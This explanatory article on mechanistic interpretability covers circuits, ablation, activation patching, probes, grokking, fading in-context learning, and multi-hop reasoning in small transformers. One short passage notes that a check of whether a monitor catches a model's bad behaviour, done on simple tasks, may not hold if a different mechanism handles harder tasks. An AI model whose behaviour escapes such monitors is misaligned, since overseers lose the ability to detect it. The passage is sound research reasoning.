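# How the internal mechanisms behind a skill change as tasks get harder

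## Mechanisms, task difficulty, and telling reuse from replacement

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training it to do this also gives it other skills, such as adding numbers, answering questions and writing programs. Researchers usually measure a skill by counting correct answers, but those in mechanistic interpretability study the calculations inside the network that produce the answers. They have worked out parts of the calculation for a number of skills, mostly in simple versions such as short sums, questions that need one or two facts, and sentences with two names in them. Models also solve harder versions of these tasks, but a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. The model may have used the same calculation as in the simple version, a longer one built on it, or a different one.

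### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every possible next token. It picks a token based on these scores, appends it to the text and runs again.

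Each layer contains many attention heads, which run in parallel, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head working at the word "is" can pick up information from the vector at "Dallas", several words earlier, and add a version of it to the vector at "is". The feed-forward block works on one token's vector at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, associates these blocks with transforming information and recalling facts.

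The components communicate through a running sum, known as the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that much later work builds on. Every component reads from the sum and adds its result back to it. If h₀ is the vector for the original token, then after layer L (leaving out a rescaling step) the sum is

h_L = h₀ + (attention₁ + feed-forward₁) + … + (attention_L + feed-forward_L)

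A component in layer 20 can use something that layer 3 wrote, because that output stays in the sum unless another component cancels it. Since contributions are added together, a researcher can also remove or replace one, rerun the later layers and see how this affects the answer.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which matters for harder problems. A step that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer, so the model can chain only so many steps before it must produce a token. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call depth the primary bottleneck for reasoning that a model does not write out. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, loosens this limit because each new token starts another pass through all the layers.

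### Mechanisms and circuits

A mechanism is the sequence of internal computations by which a model turns an input into its answer. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces most of its performance on a task. To find one, researchers represent the model as a graph, with attention heads and feed-forward blocks as nodes and a connection wherever one node's output feeds into another. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) counts more than 79,000 connections even in gemma-2-2b, a small model with two billion parameters.

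An algorithm then scores each connection by how much worse the answer gets without it, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual stopping point as the smallest set of connections that recovers at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. A circuit is thus a researcher's description of a mechanism, and it depends on the examples, the scoring method and the cut-off. Two different circuits can describe the same mechanism, which complicates much of the evidence on harder tasks.

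### Ablation, patching and probes on one example

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The question has two hops, or fact lookups, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the hops. The model might go through Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

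One way to find out is ablation, which means disabling a component and observing how the output changes. Researchers set the component's activation (the numbers it produces) to zero, to an average, or to its value on an unrelated input. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger variant on groups of features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They set the features to a negative multiple of their normal level. Suppressing the "Dallas" features also weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals.

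Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one from another input, to see whether the answer depends on it. In the basic procedure, a researcher records the activations as the model runs on the Dallas prompt and on a matching prompt about Oakland, then repeats the Dallas prompt with one activation swapped in from the Oakland run. Lindsey and colleagues did a version of this with features, turning "Texas" down and "California" up, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the ablation because the two-hop account predicts "Sacramento" specifically, while damage to a network can cause a wrong answer for many reasons.

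As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, putting a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can identify different components. In their example, a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace", the first test identifies an attention head, a neuron and the word vectors, while the second identifies only the neuron, because it lies downstream of the rest and restoring it is enough.

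The third tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. If a probe can identify the right state from the middle layers for almost any city in the prompt, the state is present in the activations, but the model's answer could still come entirely from the direct association. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network's activity that correspond to the objects, yet patching those parts no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching did flip the answer, although probes recovered little of the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) later found that ablating features used only by the probe changed a model's output much less than ablating features used by both the probe and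 the model. A probe that works on both easy and hard problems is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that one mechanism handles both.

These findings have been easiest to show on favourable examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even on those prompts it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

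### Measuring a circuit

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit retains when everything outside it is disabled. In the form that Rai and colleagues use,

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is a performance measure, typically the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. Its value is m(full) for the whole model, m(C) for the circuit alone, and m(empty) when the circuit is disabled as well. Suppose that on two-digit sums these values are 6, 5 and 1. Then f = (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.8.

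A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the disabled model. The score is above 1 when the omitted components were pushing the full model away from the correct answer, and below 0 when the circuit does worse than the disabled model. For example, a circuit that Rai and colleagues found on addition scored −0.17 on questions about which object is in which box.

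The same comparison, made between two versions of one task, is a transfer test. A researcher finds a circuit on the easy version and checks whether it is still faithful on the hard one, ideally comparing it with a circuit found directly on the hard version. A high score does not prove that only one mechanism is involved. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box questions half and half, they found a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box questions, but it contained parts of both mechanisms. Researchers could miss a change of mechanism in the same way if they extract a circuit from a mixture of easy and hard problems.

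### What makes a task harder

Difficulty has no single rigorous definition for language models, as Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*. The term is used for at least four different things.

A task can require more steps. The relevant measure here is the number of steps that depend on one another, which Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) call reasoning depth in *Beyond Context Length*. In their example, the question is which of two films, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*, came out first. Answering it takes two lookups, one for each release year, and a comparison, but the depth is two because the lookups do not depend on each other. Asking about a third film would add a lookup without necessarily adding depth.

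A task can also have a longer input. Qin and colleagues tested four models on 6,550 questions about long documents and found that input length and reasoning depth were each associated with lower scores when the other was held constant. Scores were about 1.7 percentage points lower at the 75th percentile of length than at the 25th, and about 1.6 points lower for the same comparison of depth. Depth is hard to measure, though, and the two AI models that mapped out the reasoning steps agreed on the exact depth in only 66 per cent of cases.

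Adding distractors can also make a task harder. Jin and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with ten options and added five, then ten, plausible wrong options without changing the question. Finally, rarer content can make a task harder. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave models a copying task with tokens that were either common or rare in the training text, while keeping the rule for solving it the same.

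Compositional difficulty grows because a task combines more known steps, not because the steps are new. Before today's language models, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) asked in *Compositionality decomposed* whether neural networks can recombine familiar parts into larger wholes. Of the four senses, only the first is compositional in itself. A longer input counts only if the extra length adds steps, as extra digits do in a sum, rather than padding. Distractors and rare words make the existing steps harder to carry out without adding more.

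Even the number of steps in a task should be separated from other kinds of complexity. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) described tasks as simple machines that move from state to state, and varied the number of steps separately from the number of possible states. The amount of written reasoning that worked best for a model rose with the number of steps but not with the number of states.

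Ordinary benchmarks mix different sources of difficulty. A competition mathematics problem may be longer than a school exercise, use rarer vocabulary and require an idea that the model never learned. Any of these could explain a difference in the model's internal activity between the two. Some researchers therefore build artificial tasks such as *CogniLoad* (2025), a set of logic puzzles with separate controls for intrinsic difficulty, distractors and length.

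### Reuse, extension, replacement and coexistence

Addition with longer numbers is a convenient illustration. Suppose a model has a mechanism for two-digit sums and also gets six-digit sums right.

Under reuse, the model does the harder task with the same mechanism as the easier one, so the components that add a pair of digits and pass on a carry now do this for more columns. Under extension, the model keeps that mechanism and adds steps to it, such as using the column results to work out whether a carry runs through a row of nines. Under replacement, the model uses a different mechanism for the harder task. For example, it might do short sums with something like a memorised table and long ones with a column-by-column procedure. Under coexistence, two mechanisms, such as the table and the procedure, both contribute to the same answer.

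Each outcome should leave a different pattern in experiments:

| Outcome | Transfer test | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The short-sum and long-sum circuits are each faithful on the other task | Disabling the shared components ruins both tasks |
| Extension | The long-sum circuit works on short sums, but the short-sum circuit falls short on long ones | Disabling the old components ruins both tasks; disabling the added ones ruins only long sums |
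| Replacement | Neither circuit is faithful on the other task | Disabling the short-sum components leaves long sums intact; disabling the new ones ruins them |
| Coexistence | Results vary with how much of each mechanism the circuits include | Disabling either mechanism does limited damage; disabling both ruins the task |

Real results are rarely this clear. Transfer in only one direction is the pattern expected from extension, but Rai and colleagues point out that it may also occur when two distinct mechanisms overlap. Patching can help distinguish between these explanations. If the model still uses the old column procedure for the long sum, swapping in a carry from another sum should change the answer as it would under that procedure.

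Lindsey and colleagues give a small example that looks like extension. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "4 + 5" that normally push it towards saying "9". When the model completes "(4 + 5) * 3", the same features also feed a further calculation that gives 27. The Dallas prompt shows coexistence, since the researchers found a direct shortcut to "Austin" operating alongside the route through Texas.

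Coexistence is also the easiest outcome to miss in an experiment. If one mechanism can compensate for the other, disabling either may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the disabled part was unused. Barez and colleagues warn against this inference. Showing replacement therefore requires evidence that the new mechanism performs the harder task, as well as evidence that the old one is dispensable. A model can also show several outcomes at once. In gemma-2-2b, Sun found some components that were used for sums of every length, as well as distinct families of circuits for different combinations of lengths.

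Sun argues that a model which learns a separate algorithm for each input length must fail beyond some length, because its capacity is finite, whereas one consistent algorithm could keep working. The distinction between reuse and replacement also matters for safety, because researchers often check a property, such as whether a monitor catches bad behaviour, on tasks simple enough to study closely. Such a check covers the mechanism the model uses on those tasks. If another mechanism takes over when the tasks get harder, the result may be weak evidence of how the model will behave.

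## Grokking: how a mechanism changes while the task stays the same

Researchers have seen models change their mechanisms most clearly in small networks trained from scratch on a single task. They control all the training data and can save copies of the network, called checkpoints, as often as they like. In several of these experiments, the network soon answers every training example correctly, but the way it calculates those answers keeps changing long afterwards.

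Grokking is a jump in a network's accuracy on unseen cases long after it has learned the training cases. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the first example in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in tables for operations such as addition and division in modular arithmetic, where counting returns to zero after a fixed number. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training cases right within 1,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000, then climbed to near-perfect at close to a million steps.

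Power and colleagues also found that the delay grew quickly as they removed training data. For one operation, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median training time by 40 to 50 per cent. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a network needed less than half the data it needed with most other adjustments. When they plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay in a circle.

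### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that the model uses the circle to perform addition as rotation.

The method is easier to follow modulo 7. The numbers 0 to 6 sit around a circle like hours on a clock, 51.4 degrees apart. To add 5 and 4, the method adds their angles, 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. The sum is 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. This is the right answer, because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2.

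The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them with a standard identity:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 5 and 4 this gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43), or about −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. A matching identity gives the sine. The attention heads and feed-forward block compute these values. The output weights then score each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The score is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.

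The network repeats this at several frequencies. At frequency 2 the numbers go round the circle twice, so neighbours are 102.9 degrees apart. These are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
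| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answers from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter much more modulo 113, because at any single frequency some wrong answer scores about 0.998. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They checked this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward block with values from simple trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change.

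### Three phases behind one jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could use two measures to look for its early stages in the saved checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the rotation mechanism improves. Excluded loss is the loss on training examples when those five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

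For roughly the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised the training pairs. Excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the key frequencies contributed nothing. The rotation circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while accuracy on both training and unseen pairs stayed almost flat. Performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved only in the cleanup phase, from epochs 9,400 to 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorising components.

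The jump comes late because both mechanisms add to the same output scores. On training pairs, both raise the score of the right answer, so accuracy stays perfect whichever contributes more. On unseen pairs, the memorised associations add scores unrelated to the right answer, and the rotation mechanism has to outweigh them. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, so it can stay low while the rotation mechanism's relative contribution grows, then rise quickly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, likewise found that accuracy changes sharply with the relative strength of the two mechanisms.

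This is replacement as described in the previous section, except that the task stays the same and only the amount of training changes. It is hard to detect while it is happening. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures could not have predicted when the jump would come.

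*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) cites earlier work showing that networks can solve modular addition with more than one mechanism. The circuit can vary even when the algorithm is the same. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the rule for updating weights affects how many neurons take part in the computation, and that one intervention could spread a finished circuit across more neurons without changing test accuracy.

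### Why training favours the general mechanism

A network that already gets every training example right would seem to have no reason to change. Varma and colleagues explain why it does by looking at the full quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Prediction loss keeps falling as the network's scores for correct answers grow, even after all its answers are right. Larger scores normally need larger weights, which the second term penalises. Training therefore favours the more efficient mechanism, the one that gets larger scores from smaller weights.

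Memorisation becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store each new example. The rotation algorithm is as efficient for 10,000 pairs as for 2,000. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Training should favour memorisation below that size and the general mechanism above it.

The account also requires the general mechanism to be slower to learn, because efficiency alone would not produce a delay. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two lookup tables, one that worked on unseen cases and one that did not. The simulation reproduced grokking when the general table was slower to learn but more efficient. When the general table was less efficient, performance on unseen cases never improved, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, there was no delay.

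They also measured efficiency in real networks. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to find. These networks needed larger weights to reach a given score as the dataset grew. In networks that used the trigonometric algorithm almost exclusively, dataset size did not affect the weights needed.

To test what the account predicts below the critical size, Varma and colleagues took networks that had grokked and continued training them on a small subset of the same data. When the subset was smaller than a threshold size, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from near perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. As predicted, the threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. A general mechanism can therefore disappear because later training covers too few cases, even without new or conflicting examples.

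Close to the critical size, the two mechanisms can coexist. In at least six of 200 training runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, accuracy rose late but only partially, reaching 83 per cent in one example. These runs were hard to obtain because random differences in the starting weights also affect efficiency.

The main weakness of the account is that it depends on weight decay. Power and colleagues saw grokking in a million-step run without weight decay, although Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that ordinary training itself tends towards efficient solutions.

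Other work connects grokking to the size of the weights. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that weights shrank steadily between memorisation and the start of generalisation, to a median of 42 per cent of their earlier size. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attribute grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on weight size. Varma and colleagues regard this as compatible with their own account, since very large starting weights would slow the learning of a general mechanism.

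### Phase changes without memorisation

Some sudden improvements don't involve a memorising mechanism. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studied a linear network that could not memorise its noisy training data. The gap between training and test error still closed late and abruptly. The paper suggests that "grokking" may cover several distinct phenomena.

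A phase change is a fast change in behaviour or internal structure during otherwise gradual training. Gopalani and Hu (2025) examined one in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. Their network reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. An input beginning 3, 5, 16 should give an output beginning 3, 8, 4. The network saw new random examples at every step, so it had no fixed set to memorise. It quickly learned to copy the first number, but its overall loss stayed high for some time before it suddenly learned the sums.

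During the plateau before the drop, the loss barely moved, but the share of the network's attention that went to the right input numbers gradually rose. Gopalani and Hu tested whether this mattered by changing the attention during training. When they multiplied attention at the right positions by ten, the network learned sooner, and when they reduced it to a half or a fifth, the plateau lasted longer. Starting with fully trained attention weights removed the plateau, but starting with a fully trained feed-forward block did not.

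Here the network was completing a mechanism rather than replacing one. The loss curve has a similar shape in both cases, so researchers can't tell from a sudden improvement alone which has occurred.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In some experiments, it appears during training and later fades. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traces this change in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks.

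Each training input contained two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third character to label. One of the first two was always the same type as the third, so the network could copy the label from the matching example, which is in-context learning. It could also recall the label from training, because each of the 12,800 character types had a fixed label.

The researchers told the two strategies apart by swapping the labels in the input. If training had paired character X with 24 and Y with 25, the test input paired X with 25 and Y with 24. Early in training, the network gave the label paired with the character in the input, and later it gave the label it had learned. The two strategies overlapped between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences. The final strategy was a hybrid, because the network recalled which label belonged to the character but could produce it only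 if that label appeared somewhere in the input.

Singh and colleagues found that the second-layer heads locate a label in the input and copy it to the output throughout training. In the early mechanism, first-layer heads attach information about each character to the label after it, so the second layer can find the label that follows the matching character. Later, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead, and the second layer finds the label that the model learned to associate with the character during training.

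They confirmed this by combining parts of different checkpoints. After an initial period, replacing an earlier checkpoint's second layer with the final one hardly changed its behaviour. Freezing the first layer and the input vectors at a given point in training stopped the model from changing strategy.

The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears in the first place. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network got stuck on a long plateau, but with the second layer from the finished network it learned quickly. In a separate run, the researchers used data that allowed only the hybrid strategy. Its second layer could also support in-context learning, but only if they took it from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, in-context learning did not emerge. The authors call this mixture of cooperation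 and competition "coopetition", and reproduce it in a small mathematical model:

L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁ is the error of the in-context mechanism, which consists of parts a, b and c. E₂ is the error of the hybrid, which consists of d, b and c. The shared parts b and c represent the second layer. The last term penalises having both a and d, which compete for the first layer. Because d is larger than a, it takes longer to learn. When μ is above zero, only the hybrid can bring the loss all the way down, so in the simulation a develops first and then disappears as d develops. When μ is zero, the faster in-context mechanism stays.

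This suggested that in-context learning would last if it were as accurate as the competing mechanism. To make copying easier, Singh and colleagues used a matching character in the input that was identical to the one the model was asked about. In-context learning then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model, although the 12-layer comparison model had not fully lost it either.

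The whole mechanism changed, although half of its components stayed in use. A researcher who disabled only the second-layer heads would find them essential to both strategies, and could wrongly conclude that the model had reused the old mechanism instead of replacing it.

### The circuit for two-hop questions

Grokking also occurs on two-hop questions. Wang, Yue and colleagues (*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, 2024) invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. They trained an eight-layer transformer on every individual fact and on a large sample of two-hop questions built from 95 per cent of the facts. The remaining 5 per cent appeared in training only as individual facts.

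The network reached 99 per cent accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then it had correctly answered at most 9.2 per cent of new questions built from the main set of facts. It took around 50 times as many steps to get nearly all of these right. Accuracy on questions that combined two held-out facts stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

When the finished circuit completes "Barack's wife was born in", the layers up to the fifth look up Barack's wife and store the bridge entity, Michelle, at the position of "wife". The layers above then look up Michelle's year of birth. Wang and colleagues tracked the circuit across training checkpoints with a form of activation patching. Altering the stored bridge entity hardly affected the answer at the start of grokking but affected it strongly by the end.

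They also used the logit lens, which reads an intermediate vector as though it came from the last layer. They found the bridge entity present throughout grokking, so the second lookup probably formed during this period. Before that, the network was very likely linking whole questions directly to memorised answers.

Wang and colleagues attribute the change to efficiency. One run had 273,600 two-hop training questions, or 7.2 for every fact in the main set. Memorising everything means storing those answers plus the 40,000 facts, a total of 313,600 items. The two-hop circuit needs at most 80,000 items, with one copy of each fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers.

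The speed of grokking depended on this ratio of questions to facts, and adding entities at the same ratio made little difference. The paper presents this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. The two results are consistent if grokking depends on how much the network must store to memorise the answers, relative to what it must store to generalise. Adding pairs in modular addition increases only the storage needed to memorise, whereas adding entities in the two-hop task increases the storage needed for both mechanisms.

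The need for two copies also explains the failure on held-out facts. Training only pushes the network to store a fact in the upper layers if the fact appears as the second hop of some question. The same researchers trained another network to compare two entities on an attribute such as age, which also requires two facts. This network looked up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each, and it succeeded on held-out facts.

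*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested held-out facts in each hop separately, using ordinary transformers. With longer training, the models began to answer correctly when the held-out fact was in the first hop, but never when it was in the second. Wang and colleagues had used held-out facts in both hops at once, so their test could not detect this partial success.

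### Whether grokking creates a new way of reasoning

Pan and colleagues describe grokking as a shift from memorisation to reasoning, a common reading of these results. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, support this reading with transformers that run the same layers several times. Because the weights are shared, a fact stored once is available for either hop. At first, these networks answered training questions even though the bridge entity could not be reliably read from them. Later, the bridge entity became readable and the networks answered questions that combined familiar facts in new ways. Much later, they also answered questions that used held-out facts.

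He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, dispute the common reading. They also used weight-sharing transformers and 40,000 facts, with 5 per cent held out. Their network had learned its training data by about 100,000 steps. By 300,000, the bridge entity was consistently readable on held-out questions, but accuracy on those questions levelled off only after 1 million. The researchers argue that the two-hop path already existed for the main set of facts, and that the long delay was the time held-out facts took to join it.

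To test this, they added training questions in which each relevant held-out fact appeared in both positions, always paired with a fact from the main set. The network then needed only about 0.3 million steps, and all its correct answers on held-out questions came with a readable bridge entity. Adding questions for the second position only produced what they call "fake grokking", in which accuracy again rose late, as in grokking, but the answers did not go through a readable bridge entity.

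The disagreement may partly come from the amount of two-hop training. He and colleagues used 18 questions per fact, while Kohli and colleagues used about seven. At a ratio of 18, Wang and colleagues had found that the network reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new combinations before it finished learning its training data, so He and colleagues would have had little purely memorising behaviour to observe. The network may first replace memorisation with a two-hop path, then reuse that path for more facts.

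The claim that the paths are identical also rests on the logit lens. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity correctly in 92 per cent of cases while their network was still memorising, but moving it into another question almost never produced the answer that the new bridge implied. As with probes, patching would better test whether two networks follow the same path.

He and colleagues next taught their networks 2,000 new facts, while continuing to train on 8,000 old ones and the two-hop questions built from them. The grokked network could use a new fact in the first hop almost immediately. When the new fact belonged in the second hop, the network usually found the bridge entity but failed to complete the answer until it had either another long period of training or many more examples. Sharing weights made it possible to use a fact in either position, but did not make the skill transfer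 automatically. The authors limit these conclusions to weight-sharing models, since ordinary transformers already have more difficulty with held-out facts.

Although the "fake grokked" networks had comparable accuracy on the original held-out questions, they did worse with the new facts, which they memorised but could not combine with old ones.

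## Adding reasoning steps: small models trained on two, three and four hops

In the grokking experiments, the task stayed the same while the mechanism changed. To see how difficulty affects the mechanism, a researcher has to make the task harder while keeping the facts, the wording and the network constant. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, using questions that chain two, three or four facts.

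### The cost of each extra hop

The researchers invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", and divided the people into five groups of 100. Every relation links each person to someone in the next group, so a chain of up to four relations that starts in the first group always has an answer. The training text contained every individual fact, plus a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The network had nearly the same design as GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, but started from random weights. It had to give the answer as its next token, without writing out any reasoning.

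Each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20, from 40,000 with two hops to 800,000 with three and 16 million with four. The researchers trained separate networks for each number of hops, using the 20,000 questions in the two-hop training set as their unit. The table gives accuracy on unseen questions, in per cent:

| Training questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
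| 20,000 (×1) | 99.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 (×5) | – | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 200,000 (×10) | – | 94.6 | 3.7 |
| 400,000 (×20) | – | 100 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 (×50) | – | – | 6.3 |
| 2,000,000 (×100) | – | – | 100 |

Two million questions are only an eighth of all possible four-hop questions, so the network could not have succeeded by memorising the answers.

Yao and colleagues say the data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. That is plausible, but they tested only three numbers of hops and a few training-set sizes, so the true threshold could be anywhere between 5 and 10 times the unit for three hops, and between 50 and 100 times for four. In a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations, 5 times was enough for three hops and 20 times for four. Larger GPT-2 models, with up to 770 million parameters, needed the same multiples in that smaller world.

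The researchers also tested whether questions with more hops need more training data because they involve more facts or because there are more ways to combine relations. They allowed only one relation in the first hop and one in the second. Answering still took four facts, but the network now learned from the basic 20,000 questions. The data requirement rose quickly as they allowed more relations, so they attribute most of the extra data needed to the number of combinations. However, if the first two relations never change, the network can learn them as a single lookup, which would also make the task easier.

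### One lookup after another

Yao and colleagues trained a probe for each hop, at every layer and token, to see how the network answers four-hop questions. Only the last token before the answer consistently carried all three bridge entities and the final answer.

To test whether the answer depends on these entities, they patched in the last token's activation, one layer at a time, from a question whose chain of people differs at only one hop.

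If the two chains differ only in the first bridge entity, the swap should do harm when the network is about to apply the original question's next relation to the wrong person. It should do little harm once the network has moved past that hop, because both questions have the same answer. Swapping the first bridge entity had its strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect in deeper layers. The second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the later entities mattered in deeper layers still. The network therefore seems to look up one person after another as the vector passes through the layers.

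This is good evidence about order, but it doesn't show which heads or neurons identify each entity. The swap replaces everything that the earlier layers have written at that token, so it shows how deep in the network an entity matters. The researchers also measured only how far the probability of the right answer fell, which is a weaker test than checking for a specific new answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did in the Dallas example.

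### Building the lookups in stages

Training a network on easier tasks before harder ones, called a curriculum, tests more directly whether the network extends an old mechanism as tasks get harder. Separately trained networks cannot show this, because each starts from scratch. Yao and colleagues trained one network on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, then four-hop ones. They trained another on the same questions mixed together from the start, for the same total number of training steps.

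With the curriculum, the network learned four hops from 100,000 four-hop questions, which is 5 times the unit instead of 100 times. The network with mixed training reached only 3.7 per cent accuracy after training on the same number and still needed 2 million four-hop questions to succeed. The curriculum also reduced the data needed for three hops from 10 times the unit to 2 times.

These multiples include only the hardest questions. The four-hop curriculum also used 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, for a total of 232,000. With those included, the reduction from 2 million is about 9-fold rather than 20-fold.

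In an appendix, the researchers repeated the patching at checkpoints throughout training. In the network trained directly on four-hop questions, the lookups for all three bridge entities appeared together around step 17,000. In the curriculum network, the first lookup formed during the two-hop stage, the second when three-hop questions were introduced, and the third in the last stage, each in deeper layers than the one before. Yao and colleagues conclude that the later stages build on the earlier circuits.

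This is the clearest case of extension among the experiments on small models. The patching results match the behaviour, since a network that already has two lookups should need fewer examples to learn a third. The comparison with mixed training also rules out that the easier questions help simply by being in the data.

The study includes no transfer test or ablation, so it does not show that the two-hop circuit is still faithful after the last stage or that disabling it would ruin four-hop answers. According to the appendix, the researchers tested the first bridge entity in stage 1, the second in stages 2 and 3, and the third in stage 3. The direct evidence that an old lookup survives further training is therefore limited to the second bridge entity. That entity's effect could also stay in the same layers while the components that produce it change.

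The two kinds of training also differed in more than the order of the questions. Each curriculum stage restarted the schedule that controls the size of the weight updates, while the mixed network went through it once. Restarting the schedule on mixed data would show how much this matters. Every curriculum stage also kept the easier questions in the training set, so training continued to reinforce the network's old lookups. The result does not show what happens when training moves on to hard questions alone.

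Here too, extension describes the course of training more than its result. The directly trained network developed the same layer-by-layer arrangement without practising any two-hop questions, so this pattern in the finished networks cannot be used to tell which one learned in stages.

### How many layers the hops require

Yao and colleagues argue that the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the number of hops. They prove that for some sets of relations, a transformer that answers k-hop questions needs

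L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, p the number of bits used to store each number, d the length of the vectors and H the number of attention heads per layer.

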